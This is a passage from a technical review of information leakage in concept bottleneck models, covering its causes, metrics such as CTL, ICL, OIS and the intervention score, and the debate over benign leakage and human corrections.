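They then trained models with probability scores at low, medium and high $\lambda$ on each dataset, giving 15 comparisons between a complete and an incomplete set. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of them. Task accuracy with the incomplete set dropped at high $\lambda$, but at low $\lambda$ it stayed about as high as with the full set because leakage made up for the missing labels.

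The braking example has the same cause. Adding "pedestrian" would complete the concept set, and $f$ could then predict braking from the labels. Without that concept, a model has to leak or make mistakes. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on the birds, models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lose more accuracy than the others as the number of training concepts shrinks.

### A label predictor that is too simple

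Leakage can occur even with a complete concept set if $f$ cannot compute the task from the concepts. Designers often make $f$ linear so that a person can read its weights, but a linear predictor can only use a weighted sum of the concept scores. For instance, it cannot represent "exactly one of the two concepts is present", and even with the true concept labels it gets at most three of the four combinations right.

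An encoder can solve this problem for $f$ by adjusting the scores. These numbers are again invented:

| True labels | Exactly one present? | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the linear rule "answer yes if the sum exceeds 1.25" is always right. The two scores together contain no more information about the task than the two labels do, because the labels determine the answer. But the first label alone provides 0 bits about the task, while the first score alone provides 1 bit, because each of its four values goes with a single answer. The score can do this only because it also reveals the second concept. Leakage between concepts can therefore become leakage about the task even when the concept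 set is complete.

Parisini and colleagues tested this cause by adding non-linear terms to the tasks of the three synthetic datasets while keeping $f$ linear. Leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision generally did not compensate. They also point out that this cause resembles a missing concept, because in both cases a predictor trained on the true concept labels does not predict the task well. Trying more flexible predictors on those labels helps distinguish the two. If one succeeds, the concepts were sufficient and the original predictor was too simple.

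One of the three tests is questionable. The modified TabularToy task, as printed, is positive when $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - c_1c_2 \geq 2$. Checking all eight combinations shows that this requires the third concept and at least one of the others. A linear predictor can represent that exactly as $c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3 \geq 3$, yet Parisini and colleagues report that one reached only 68.7% on the true labels. Either the printed formula differs from the one they used, or something other than non-linearity, such as a missing bias term, limited its accuracy. The two shape datasets, with baselines of 80.7% and 85.9%, are better evidence.

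### How hard scores leak through mistakes

Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. Their hard models are also independently trained, so $f$ cannot learn from the encoder's mistakes.

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues offers some evidence about predictors that do train on an error-prone encoder's hard scores. They trained a joint CBM on the original bird annotations, in which one crowdworker labelled each photograph, instead of the majority-voted labels. Its concept predictions matched the annotations about 80% of the time. They then cut its scores to 0 or 1 and trained a linear predictor on them, and this predictor named the species correctly 52% of the time. The best predictor they could train on the annotators' labels reached 37.5%. The hard scores therefore contained more information about the species than the labels they were supposed to reproduce,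 and the extra information had to lie in the pattern of disagreements between the scores and the labels.

A likely explanation is that the encoder recognises the species from the whole bird and then predicts the attributes typical of that species, whether or not the photograph shows them. Some of its disagreements with the crowdworkers' labels may be corrections, since training on thousands of photographs can average out individual errors. But even a correction based on the species adds information that the label for that photograph did not contain.

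Saralajew and colleagues tested how much depends on the encoder seeing the whole bird by restricting what each feature could cover. They trained these encoders only on concepts, with majority-voted labels.

| Area each feature can cover | Concept accuracy | Species named from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
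| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

They conclude that most of the species information in the scores comes from context beyond a local patch. The table supports that, but not all of the information is leakage. The majority-voted labels are enough to identify the species, so an encoder that predicts them less accurately will also reveal less about the species. Concept accuracy falls with every step down the table, and this must account for part of the decline in species information.

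The audit also finds that extra information can enter the scores through features that all the concepts share. Leaving aside the constant $b$, a logit is the product of the length of $w$, the length of the feature vector $h(x)$, and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle reflects how well the input matches a particular concept. The length of $h(x)$ scales all the concepts' logits at once. In a standard CBM, this length correlated at 0.575 with the number of concepts whose scores were close to their maximum. Removing the lengths made task accuracy fall sharply, which suggests that they carried information about the species.

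### Enough projections preserve everything

CBMs trained without human concept labels often use a pretrained model such as CLIP, which maps each image to an embedding $z$ of $d$ numbers and each concept phrase to a vector $t_j$ in the same space. The concept score is the projection $s_j = t_j \cdot z$. How much information about the image gets through to the scores depends largely on how many concepts there are compared with $d$.

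When $d = 2$, an image with embedding $(3, 1)$ has scores of 4 and 2 for two concepts with vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the embedding can be recovered exactly from the scores. This calculation doesn't depend on what the two concepts are called.

The same holds in any dimension. If we stack the concept vectors into a matrix $T$, then $s = Tz$. If $d$ of the vectors are linearly independent, there is a matrix $T^{+}$ with $T^{+}T = I$, so $z = T^{+}s$ and the scores keep all the information in the embedding. Any linear classifier on the embedding, $w \cdot z + b$, is then also a linear classifier on the scores, $(w^\top T^{+})s + b$.

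With fewer concepts than dimensions, some information is lost. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound on the loss for $k$ random concept vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The expected squared error in reproducing a linear classifier with weights $w$ is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

and zero for $k \geq d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the embeddings along any direction. (It is unrelated to the concept-loss weight $\lambda$.) The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added.

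Proposition 4.1 of *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) applies the idea to classification. If a linear classifier can separate the classes in the embedding, then on the order of $d$ random concepts preserve that separation with high probability. Wang and Paschke tested this on CIFAR-10 with 512-dimensional embeddings. Each concept, such as "river bright stone", was one to five words drawn at random from an English word list.

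| Random phrases | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% |
| 32 | 84.0% |
| 64 | 89.8% |
| 128 | 91.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% |
| None (classifier reads the embedding) | 94.6% |

Accuracy rises much faster than the bound suggests. At 64 phrases the bound has dropped by only an eighth, but the model is already right nine times out of ten. This is because the bound applies to reproducing a classifier's exact outputs, while choosing among ten classes only requires the right output to be the largest. At 512 phrases, a two-point gap remains. Real phrase vectors are not Gaussian, and many probably point in similar directions, which makes the embedding harder to recover in training.

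On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, Wang and Paschke used 1,000 concepts, almost twice the number of embedding dimensions. Accuracy was 72.8% with random phrases, 73.1% and 72.9% with two curated concept sets, and 73.0% with the embedding itself, so the choice of concepts made no measurable difference. The choice mattered more for the birds, where they used 400 concepts, fewer than the number of embedding dimensions. Accuracy there was 65.1% with one curated set and 52.2% with random phrases.

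Strictly speaking, the definition of leakage does not apply to "river bright stone", because no annotator could say whether a photograph of a frog has that property. The random phrases show how little accuracy depends on meaning in this kind of model, and the label predictor can still use a phrase's score without regard to its meaning when the phrase does make sense. In one example from Wang and Paschke, the label predictor used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" as directions in the embedding space, and they were among the concepts that contributed most to classifying a photograph as a cat.

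Replacing predicted concept scores with the true values also tests what the label predictor has learned. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* ran this test on LF-CBM, which learns projections that imitate CLIP's scores and had stayed accurate on shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10, replacing 50 of the 143 scores lowered LF-CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, but raised a hard CBM's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%. A mismatch of scale may explain part of LF-CBM's loss, because its projections do not naturally take the values 0 and 1. But a predictor that relied on what the concepts mean should have improved with the correct values, as the hard CBM did.

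## How is leakage measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Concept accuracy counts how many scores fall on the correct side of a threshold, so it does not change when a model encodes other information by shifting scores without moving them across the threshold. Parisini and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of models that had nearly identical accuracy on the concepts and the task. They gave each label predictor the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores, then compared its accuracy with that of a predictor trained on the true concept labels.

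| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
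| 3dshapes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both 3dshapes models make practically no mistakes. But when the model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ receives the correct concept values, it gets about two-thirds of the task labels wrong. The AUC of the concept scores doesn't distinguish the models in each pair either. It is 1 whenever all images that have the concept score higher than all images that lack it, however much the scores vary within each group. Parisini and colleagues selected these pairs to make the point, so the table doesn't show how common such gaps are.

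### The intervention score

The last column of the table is the intervention score,

$$S_{int} = A_{ref} - A_{true}.$$

Here $A_{true}$ is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given the true concept labels, and $A_{ref}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of predictor trained on those labels. $A_{ref}$ is the baseline so that a missing concept or an overly simple predictor does not by itself count as leakage.

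Parisini and colleagues write that a good intervention score does not rule out leakage, and that a poor one always indicates it. The second claim is too strong for predictors that take logits as input. A predictor trained on values around −6 and 6 may do badly on 0 and 1 simply because it was never trained on such values.

The claim about good scores is easier to support. Concept embedding models can have an intervention score of zero even when their vectors hold a lot of information about the task. This is because an intervention only selects one of two vectors the model has already computed from the image. The intervention score is also a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't show which concept leaks or what the extra information is about.

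### Impurity scores

The 2021 purity test measured how well each concept score predicts the other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this idea into the oracle impurity score (OIS). For each pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict the true label of concept $j$ from the score of concept $i$, and its AUC becomes one entry of a matrix $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. A second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, records how well the true labels predict one another. The OIS measures the distance between the two:

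$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F.$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose there are three independent concepts, and each score predicts the other two with an AUC of 0.65, about the level that Mahinpei and colleagues found. Each label would predict the other two with an AUC of 0.5, so six entries differ by 0.15 and the OIS is $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{6 \times 0.15^2} \approx 0.24$.

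Parisini and colleagues found that the OIS was well above zero even for hard, independently trained models, which they regard as free of leakage. It was about as high for these models as for the leaky ones in the table above. This may be because the formula uses squared differences, which never cancel. Random errors in the AUCs therefore always push the OIS up, and a score that predicts other concepts worse than the label does also counts as impure. The OIS also varies from one evaluation to the next because each evaluation trains new networks. Its confidence intervals were too wide to separate the matched pairs.

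The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same 2023 paper, is designed to detect information spread across several scores. For each true concept, a classifier tries to predict the concept from all the scores except those most closely related to it, which are called its niche. The NIS is the classifier's performance averaged over concepts and over different cut-offs for the niche. A value of 0.5 means the remaining scores contain nothing about the concepts, and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

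The NIS does not subtract a baseline for real correlations between concepts. If black wings usually come with a black tail, the "black tail" score will help predict black wings even in a model without leakage. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, the NIS was high for every hard model and tended to fall as leakage rose.

The two impurity scores, OIS and NIS, do not measure leakage about the task label or show which part of the image a concept score depends on. Raman and colleagues found that both indicated models were pure even when the concept scores depended heavily on the wrong part of the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) relies on the OIS and NIS to show that its training method reduces leakage, and these problems weaken that evidence.

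### Excess mutual information

Parisini and colleagues instead compare the mutual information of the scores with that of the labels. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(Y; \hat{c}_i) - I(Y; c_i)\}}{H(Y)}.$$

In the example of the plastic bag and the pedestrian, the "obstacle" score contains 0.811 bits about whether the driver brakes, and the label contains 0.311 bits. The entropy $H(Y)$ is also 0.811 bits, so

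$$\text{CTL} = \frac{0.811 - 0.311}{0.811} \approx 0.62.$$

Leaked information accounts for 62% of the initial uncertainty about braking. A CTL of 0 means the score is no more informative about the task than the label is.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares two concepts, $i$ and $j$. It scales the information that two variables $u$ and $v$ share by their entropies,

$$N(u, v) = \frac{I(u; v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}},$$

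and subtracts the result for the labels from the result for the scores:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\}.$$

The second term removes correlations that already exist between the labels, which the NIS does not do. The two concepts must be different, because interconcept leakage defined as $I(\hat{C}_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i)$ could never occur. $I(C_i; C_i)$ equals the entropy of $C_i$, and no score can contain more information about $C_i$ than that.

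The overall CTL is the average over all concepts, and the overall ICL is the average over all pairs. Alshami and colleagues adopted the average CTL for their November 2026 benchmark and added a purity measure. For each true concept, they find the two scores that agree with it best and report the gap in agreement between them. A large gap means that one score matches the concept much better than the others do, but that score may not be the one named after the concept.

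ICL values from different papers may not be comparable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms by the entropies of the scores, whereas the original formula divides the label term by the entropies of the labels. Suppose two concepts always have the same label, which is "yes" half the time, and always have the same score, which takes four equally common values. The scores share 2 bits of information and the labels share 1. The original formula gives $2/2 - 1/1 = 0$, while the modified one gives $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$.

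### Conditioning on the labels

Makonnen and colleagues measure how much all the scores together add to all the labels:

$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C).$$

In the braking example, this is half a bit, the same as the difference in the CTL's numerator. The two quantities can come apart, however. For a single concept, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y; \hat{c} \mid c) = \big[I(\hat{c}; Y) - I(c; Y)\big] + I(Y; c \mid \hat{c}).$$

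The last term is the information the true label would still add if we already knew the score. It is zero when the score determines the true label. When it doesn't, the information the score loses about its own concept can offset the information it leaks, and the CTL measures only the difference.

The four invented examples below show how far the measures can disagree.

| Example | CTL | ICL | $I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C)$ |
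|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle" score that separates bags from pedestrians | 0.62 | only one concept | 0.5 bits |
| Two scores adjusted so that a linear predictor can recognise "exactly one present" | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| "Black wings" score that reports the bird's size instead | 0 | only one concept | 1 bit |
| Two scores that encode the task only in combination | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the linear-predictor example from the previous section, with all four label combinations equally common, each score alone determines both the answer and the other score, so CTL and ICL are both at their maximum. The conditional measure is zero, as it is for any complete concept set, so it cannot detect leakage from one concept to another in this example.

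In the "black wings" example, the task is to tell apart four equally common bird species. Wing colour and size each provide one bit about the species, so a "black wings" score that encodes size instead has a CTL of 0. The mistake would show up in concept accuracy, since the score would be right about wing colour only half the time.

In the last example, two independent concepts have scores that are always on the correct side of 0.5. Each score is either strong (0.1 or 0.9) or weak (0.2 or 0.8), and the task label is 1 when both are strong or both are weak. Neither score alone contains any information about the task label or the other score, but together they determine the label. CTL and ICL cannot detect this leakage because they use only one score or one pair of scores at a time.

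To estimate the two entropies in the conditional measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the task from the labels and another to predict it from both the labels and the scores. Each classifier's average log loss on test data estimates the corresponding entropy. Since an imperfect classifier has a higher expected loss than an ideal one, both estimates tend to be too high. If the classifier that receives the scores fails to use them well, the leakage estimate is too low and can even be negative.

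They tested the method on synthetic data with up to 10,000 examples, 2,500 features and 200 concepts. Some features determined the concept labels, and others affected only the scores and the task label. They set 30 levels of leakage per configuration by moving features from one group to the other. The estimates fell in almost every configuration as leakage decreased, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which the quantity itself can't be, but only in the smallest settings. The tests don't establish that the estimate's value in bits is correct, and they include no real images.

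### Do the scores predict what interventions do?

Parisini and colleagues checked their scores against the intervention score. They trained at least 60 models in each of eight settings, varying $\lambda$ and using both probabilities and logits. The table gives the correlation of each leakage measure with $S_{int}$, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Setting | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
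| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

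The CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS in all eight settings, and its correlation was statistically significant in each. The ICL's correlation was significant in five. It was slightly lower than the OIS's in three settings, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform the OIS on all datasets.

The result is weakest for the skin-lesion dataset, HAM10K, where a correlation of 0.49 means that the CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score. HAM10K is also the only medical dataset of the eight and one of only two with real photographs.

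Even the high correlations leave some doubt, because the models within a setting differ mainly in $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ tends to worsen concept accuracy, leakage and interventions together, so almost any measure of concept quality might correlate with $S_{int}$. The matched pairs are better evidence that the CTL and ICL provide information beyond concept accuracy, since both scores identified the leakier model in every pair, but there are only three pairs. Agreement with $S_{int}$ also cannot show that the new scores detect any leakage that $S_{int}$ itself misses.

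### Limits of the estimates

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. This works reasonably well for single numbers, but in many dimensions the estimates have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. The CTL subtracts the task information in a label from the task information in a score. If the score is a 16-dimensional vector, as in their concept embedding models, the two estimates have different biases and the subtraction becomes unreliable. For those models, Parisini and colleagues leave out the label term and compare only the information in different models' vectors. This can show that one model's vectors contain more task information than another's, but not how much more they contain than the labels.

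The ICL is also guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for variables with a finite number of possible values. Soft scores are continuous, and differential entropy, the usual substitute for entropy with continuous variables, can be negative, so dividing by it can give a value outside that range. The CTL avoids this problem because it divides by the entropy of the task label.

An average CTL can hide a single concept that leaks heavily. If one of the 112 bird concepts had a CTL of 0.62 and the rest had a CTL of zero, the average would be below 0.006. Parisini and colleagues also report scores for each concept, and they found that leakage varied between concepts. In the dSprites pair, for example, one concept leaked about equally in both models, while others leaked by different amounts. Anyone relying on one variable, such as "obstacle", needs the CTL for that variable.

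### Shuffled labels and true concepts

Behavioural tests avoid estimating mutual information. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the shuffled-label test gives each training image the full set of concept labels from another image and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another but are no longer related to the images.

The test covered a hard CBM, LF-CBM, the paper's own LC-CBM and a stochastic CBM. The last two model the dependencies between concepts, which might in principle open another route for leakage. The results below are for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, where a model passes if its accuracy falls to the chance level of 1%.

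| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| LC-CBM | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| LF-CBM | 65.3% |

LF-CBM is about as accurate here as with the real labels (64.8% in the same paper), so the concept names contribute almost nothing to its accuracy.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. A hard encoder that cannot predict its shuffled labels will probably output the most common value for each concept, which gives the label predictor no information. The test would then miss leakage through an encoder's systematic mistakes, which only arise when it has learned something about the concepts. The test also retrains the model, so it evaluates a design and its training procedure rather than a particular trained network, which may behave differently. The comparison didn't include an ordinary soft CBM, the design in which most earlier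 studies found leakage.

The true-concept test used the models trained on real labels and replaced all of their concept predictions with true values, whereas the earlier test of LF-CBM replaced only 50. This raised the accuracy of LC-CBM, the hard CBM and the stochastic CBM, but sharply lowered that of LF-CBM. The replacement values for LF-CBM were the average scores of training images with the same concept label, rather than 0 or 1, so an unfamiliar scale is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the "true" values in this test came from CLIP, not from people.

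In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast using human annotations of photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% in a CBM trained on the annotations, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% in a label-free CBM, the same type as LF-CBM. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Giving a model its own answers

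The true-concept test mixes two effects. It corrects the model's mistakes, which should help, and it removes extra information from the scores, which hurts a model that depends on leakage. If the corrections help more than removing the information hurts, the test will not reveal the leakage.

Skirzyński and colleagues separated these effects by intervening with each model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. This doesn't change whether any concept is predicted to be present, so any loss of accuracy must come from the information lost in rounding or from how the model handles interventions.

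The experiment used computer-drawn robots of two fictional types, "Glorps" and "Drents", and a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. In the condition below, the concept list covers only six of the ten foot shapes, so it cannot describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. The experiment compared a standard CBM with a concept embedding model (CEM); ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions; and ECBM, which learns how well images, concepts and task labels fit together. The accuracy changes are for the robots that received interventions, averaged over corrections of up to one, up to three and all concepts.

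| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points | +9.3 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points | −6.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points | +3.5 points |

Replacing the CEM's concept scores with true values improves its accuracy, but replacing them with its own yes-or-no answers lowers it by 18 points. Correcting the wrong answers therefore added about 27 points, which hid a large loss. Some of that loss may come from discarding legitimate uncertainty, since a score of 0.55 becomes a plain "yes". The researchers also intervened only on robots whose predicted type was likely to change, where uncertainty matters most.

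The standard CBM has a CTL well above ECBM's but loses nothing when it receives its own answers, because its label predictor was trained on true concept labels and never learned to use the extra information. The CTL measures the information in the scores, whether or not the predictor uses it.

ECBM shows the opposite mismatch. It has almost no measurable leakage because it predicts the robot's type directly from the image and switches to the concepts only after an intervention. When CLIP supplied the concept labels for training, ECBM lost 44.5 points from that switch, even with its own answers. The CTL and ICL values come from one training run, but ECBM's design explains its low scores, because neither measure can detect information that reaches the answer without passing through the concept scores.

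## Does leakage do harm, or can it be harmless?

Critics say that leakage causes a person's corrections to have unexpected effects, makes the model's explanations misleading, and makes the model behave worse on unfamiliar data. In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga answered the first two criticisms, arguing that the case against leakage is inconclusive and that most practical models need some of it, but did not try to refute the third. Espinosa Zarlenga also led the 2025 study behind the third criticism and co-wrote an October 2026 paper that finds a gap in that defence of leakage.

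### A true correction can make the answer worse

The driving model with one concept, "obstacle", scores plastic bags at 0.70 and pedestrians at 0.98, and predicts braking when the score is above 0.85. Suppose a person looks at a bag and confirms that it is an obstacle, which is how the annotators labelled it. This sets the score to 1, so the model now predicts braking for the bag. The person was right about the concept, but the correction replaced the only number the model could use to tell the bag from a pedestrian.

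Some real models respond to corrections about as badly. Espinosa Zarlenga trained several designs on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts, then corrected more and more of those concepts at test time. Three designs failed to become more accurate: a jointly trained model that passes logits, a concept embedding model (CEM) trained without simulated interventions, and a large Hybrid CBM. The Hybrid CBM gives the label predictor 500 unnamed activations alongside the concept scores. These activations form a side channel, a path from the image to the answer that bypasses the named concepts.

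Other leaky designs did well in the same test. A CEM trained with simulated interventions, a ProbCBM and a Hybrid CBM with a small side channel all gained about as much from corrections as an independently trained CBM, or more. With all 112 concepts, even the three failing designs improved, though less than the independent model. Leakage can therefore make corrections less effective, but it doesn't always.

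Espinosa Zarlenga attributes the difference to two conditions: a correction must leave the leaked information in place, and training must prepare the label predictor for corrected values. The driving model does not meet the first condition, because its only score has to hold both the concept and the leaked information.

### Why concept embedding models tolerate corrections

For each concept, a CEM passes the label predictor a mixture of two vectors, $v^+$ for "present" and $v^-$ for "absent", weighted by the concept score. With 22 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, as in these experiments, the label predictor receives 352 numbers. Correcting a concept only selects one of its two vectors, so any other information about the image in that vector still reaches the label predictor.

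Suppose $v^+$ for "obstacle" is $(1, 0.1)$ when the image shows a bag and $(1, 0.9)$ when it shows a pedestrian. The first number represents the presence of an obstacle, and the second represents whether it is a bag or a pedestrian. When a person confirms that there is an obstacle, the second number doesn't change, and the model still doesn't brake for the bag.

Simulated interventions, applied here to each concept with probability 0.25, prepare the label predictor for corrections. They also let the encoder put more task information into whichever vector the true label will select, a side effect that Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage.

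Alignment leakage makes a CEM's response to corrections harder to interpret. For example, the encoder may give "black wings" an uncertain score of 0.5 when only $v^+$ reveals the species. The mixture then contains the species information at half strength. Correcting the score to 1 brings that information to full strength, so accuracy can rise even if the label predictor has learned nothing about black wings.

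Leakage also makes "what if" questions less reliable. A radiologist who asks whether the diagnosis would change if the joint space were normal sets the concept to a value that is false for this patient. The simulated interventions only select the vector for the true value, so the label predictor gets little training on the other vector at full strength. A changed diagnosis might mean that joint space matters, or only that the other vector holds less information about the patient.

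### The case for some leakage

The argument that leakage can be harmless starts from the fact that most concept sets are incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how much task accuracy models lose as a result. They trained models on bird photographs and, separately, on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, first with all the concepts and then with a random quarter or tenth of them. The table gives task accuracy without corrections.

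| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, 25% | Animals, all concepts | Animals, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Joint CBM with probability scores | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The joint CBM lost 14.5 points on the birds and 11.2 on the animals. The Hybrid CBM and the CEM, which have more room for extra information, never lost much more than two points. If the concepts don't determine the task label, the label predictor must either get the missing information $I(Y;X \mid C)$ by some other route or do without it. Espinosa Zarlenga considers doing without it impractical and cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

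The proposal is to allow leakage of a kind that leaves the concepts usable, called benign leakage. It assumes that each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Writing $R$ for all the residuals together and $-i$ for "all concepts except $i$", the two conditions are:

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

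$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

In the example of the four equally common birds, "black wings" provides one of the two bits needed to identify the species, and size provides the other. Sufficiency requires the residual to supply the missing bit. A residual that holds only the bird's size does this, and the "black wings" score still contributes its bit, as localization requires. A residual that holds the whole species also satisfies sufficiency, but the score then adds no information, so localization fails and the label predictor can ignore any correction to the score.

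### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training example, the model replaces every concept score with its true label, leaves the residual as it is, and computes the task loss again:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, R(x)), y)\big].$$

The link to sufficiency takes two steps. If $L_Y$ is cross-entropy and $f$ is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is the uncertainty that remains about the task label once the true concepts and the residual are known:

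$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, which should be as high as possible for sufficiency.

Localization has no comparable derivation. Espinosa Zarlenga instead appeals to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. During training, the true concept value always arrives in the same place, and reading it there is simpler than encoding it a second time in the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this by training an ordinary network without any concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept scores when computing $L_{int}$. Correcting those neurons then improved the network's accuracy, and the neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

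That is well above chance but below the 0.94 of models trained with a concept loss. The simplicity argument also leaves out the ordinary task loss, which is still part of training and uses predicted scores. When some of those scores are wrong, a second copy of the concept in the residual lowers the task loss, so training contains incentives both for and against localization.

The main test uses the bird data with 22 concepts. It compares an independently trained CBM, the non-leaky baseline, with a Hybrid CBM that has 500 unnamed activations and was trained with $L_{int}$.

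| | Hybrid CBM with $L_{int}$ | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC of the concept scores | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The Hybrid CBM classifies far more species correctly and predicts the concepts almost equally well. It also responds to corrections, unlike the same design without $L_{int}$. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the area under its intervention curve, a plot of accuracy against the share of concepts corrected, is larger than the independent model's. That comparison is less informative, because a curve that starts 26 points higher can have a larger area even if corrections add less.

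Experiments on four other sets of concepts gave similar results, with two qualifications. On SUN, a set of scene photographs with about 20 examples per class, the models tended to memorise training images through the side channel, so 75% of the side channel's neurons were switched off at random during training. On the animal dataset with 9 of 85 concepts, joint CBMs with ordinary probability scores were at first more accurate than the independent model but lost accuracy when corrections began. $L_{int}$ cannot preserve leaked information that a correction overwrites.

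### Do the two conditions prevent harm?

In their October 2026 reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues answer no. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average task loss above its level before any correction. They prove that corrections can be harmful even in a model that satisfies localization exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes. The harm can be arbitrarily large because they measure it in squared error, which has no upper limit.

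An invented example with the four birds shows how a correction can backfire. Suppose the encoder gets "black wings" backwards in one photo in ten, equally often for every species. The residual holds the bird's size and a flag that is on in exactly those photos. The label predictor reverses the wing score whenever the flag is on, so it names every bird correctly.

Both conditions hold exactly. The residual supplies the bit that the true label lacks, and given the residual, the score supplies the other bit. If a person then corrects the backwards scores, the flag stays on, so the label predictor reverses the corrected values and the model gets every corrected photo wrong.

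The theorem damages the original defence less than it may appear to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representations alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because that also depends on the label predictor. The 2026 defence presents benign leakage as necessary for a model that is accurate and correctable, and relies on $L_{int}$ for the rest. In the example, $L_{int}$ would work as intended and penalise a label predictor that reverses correct scores, because it is computed with every score correct.

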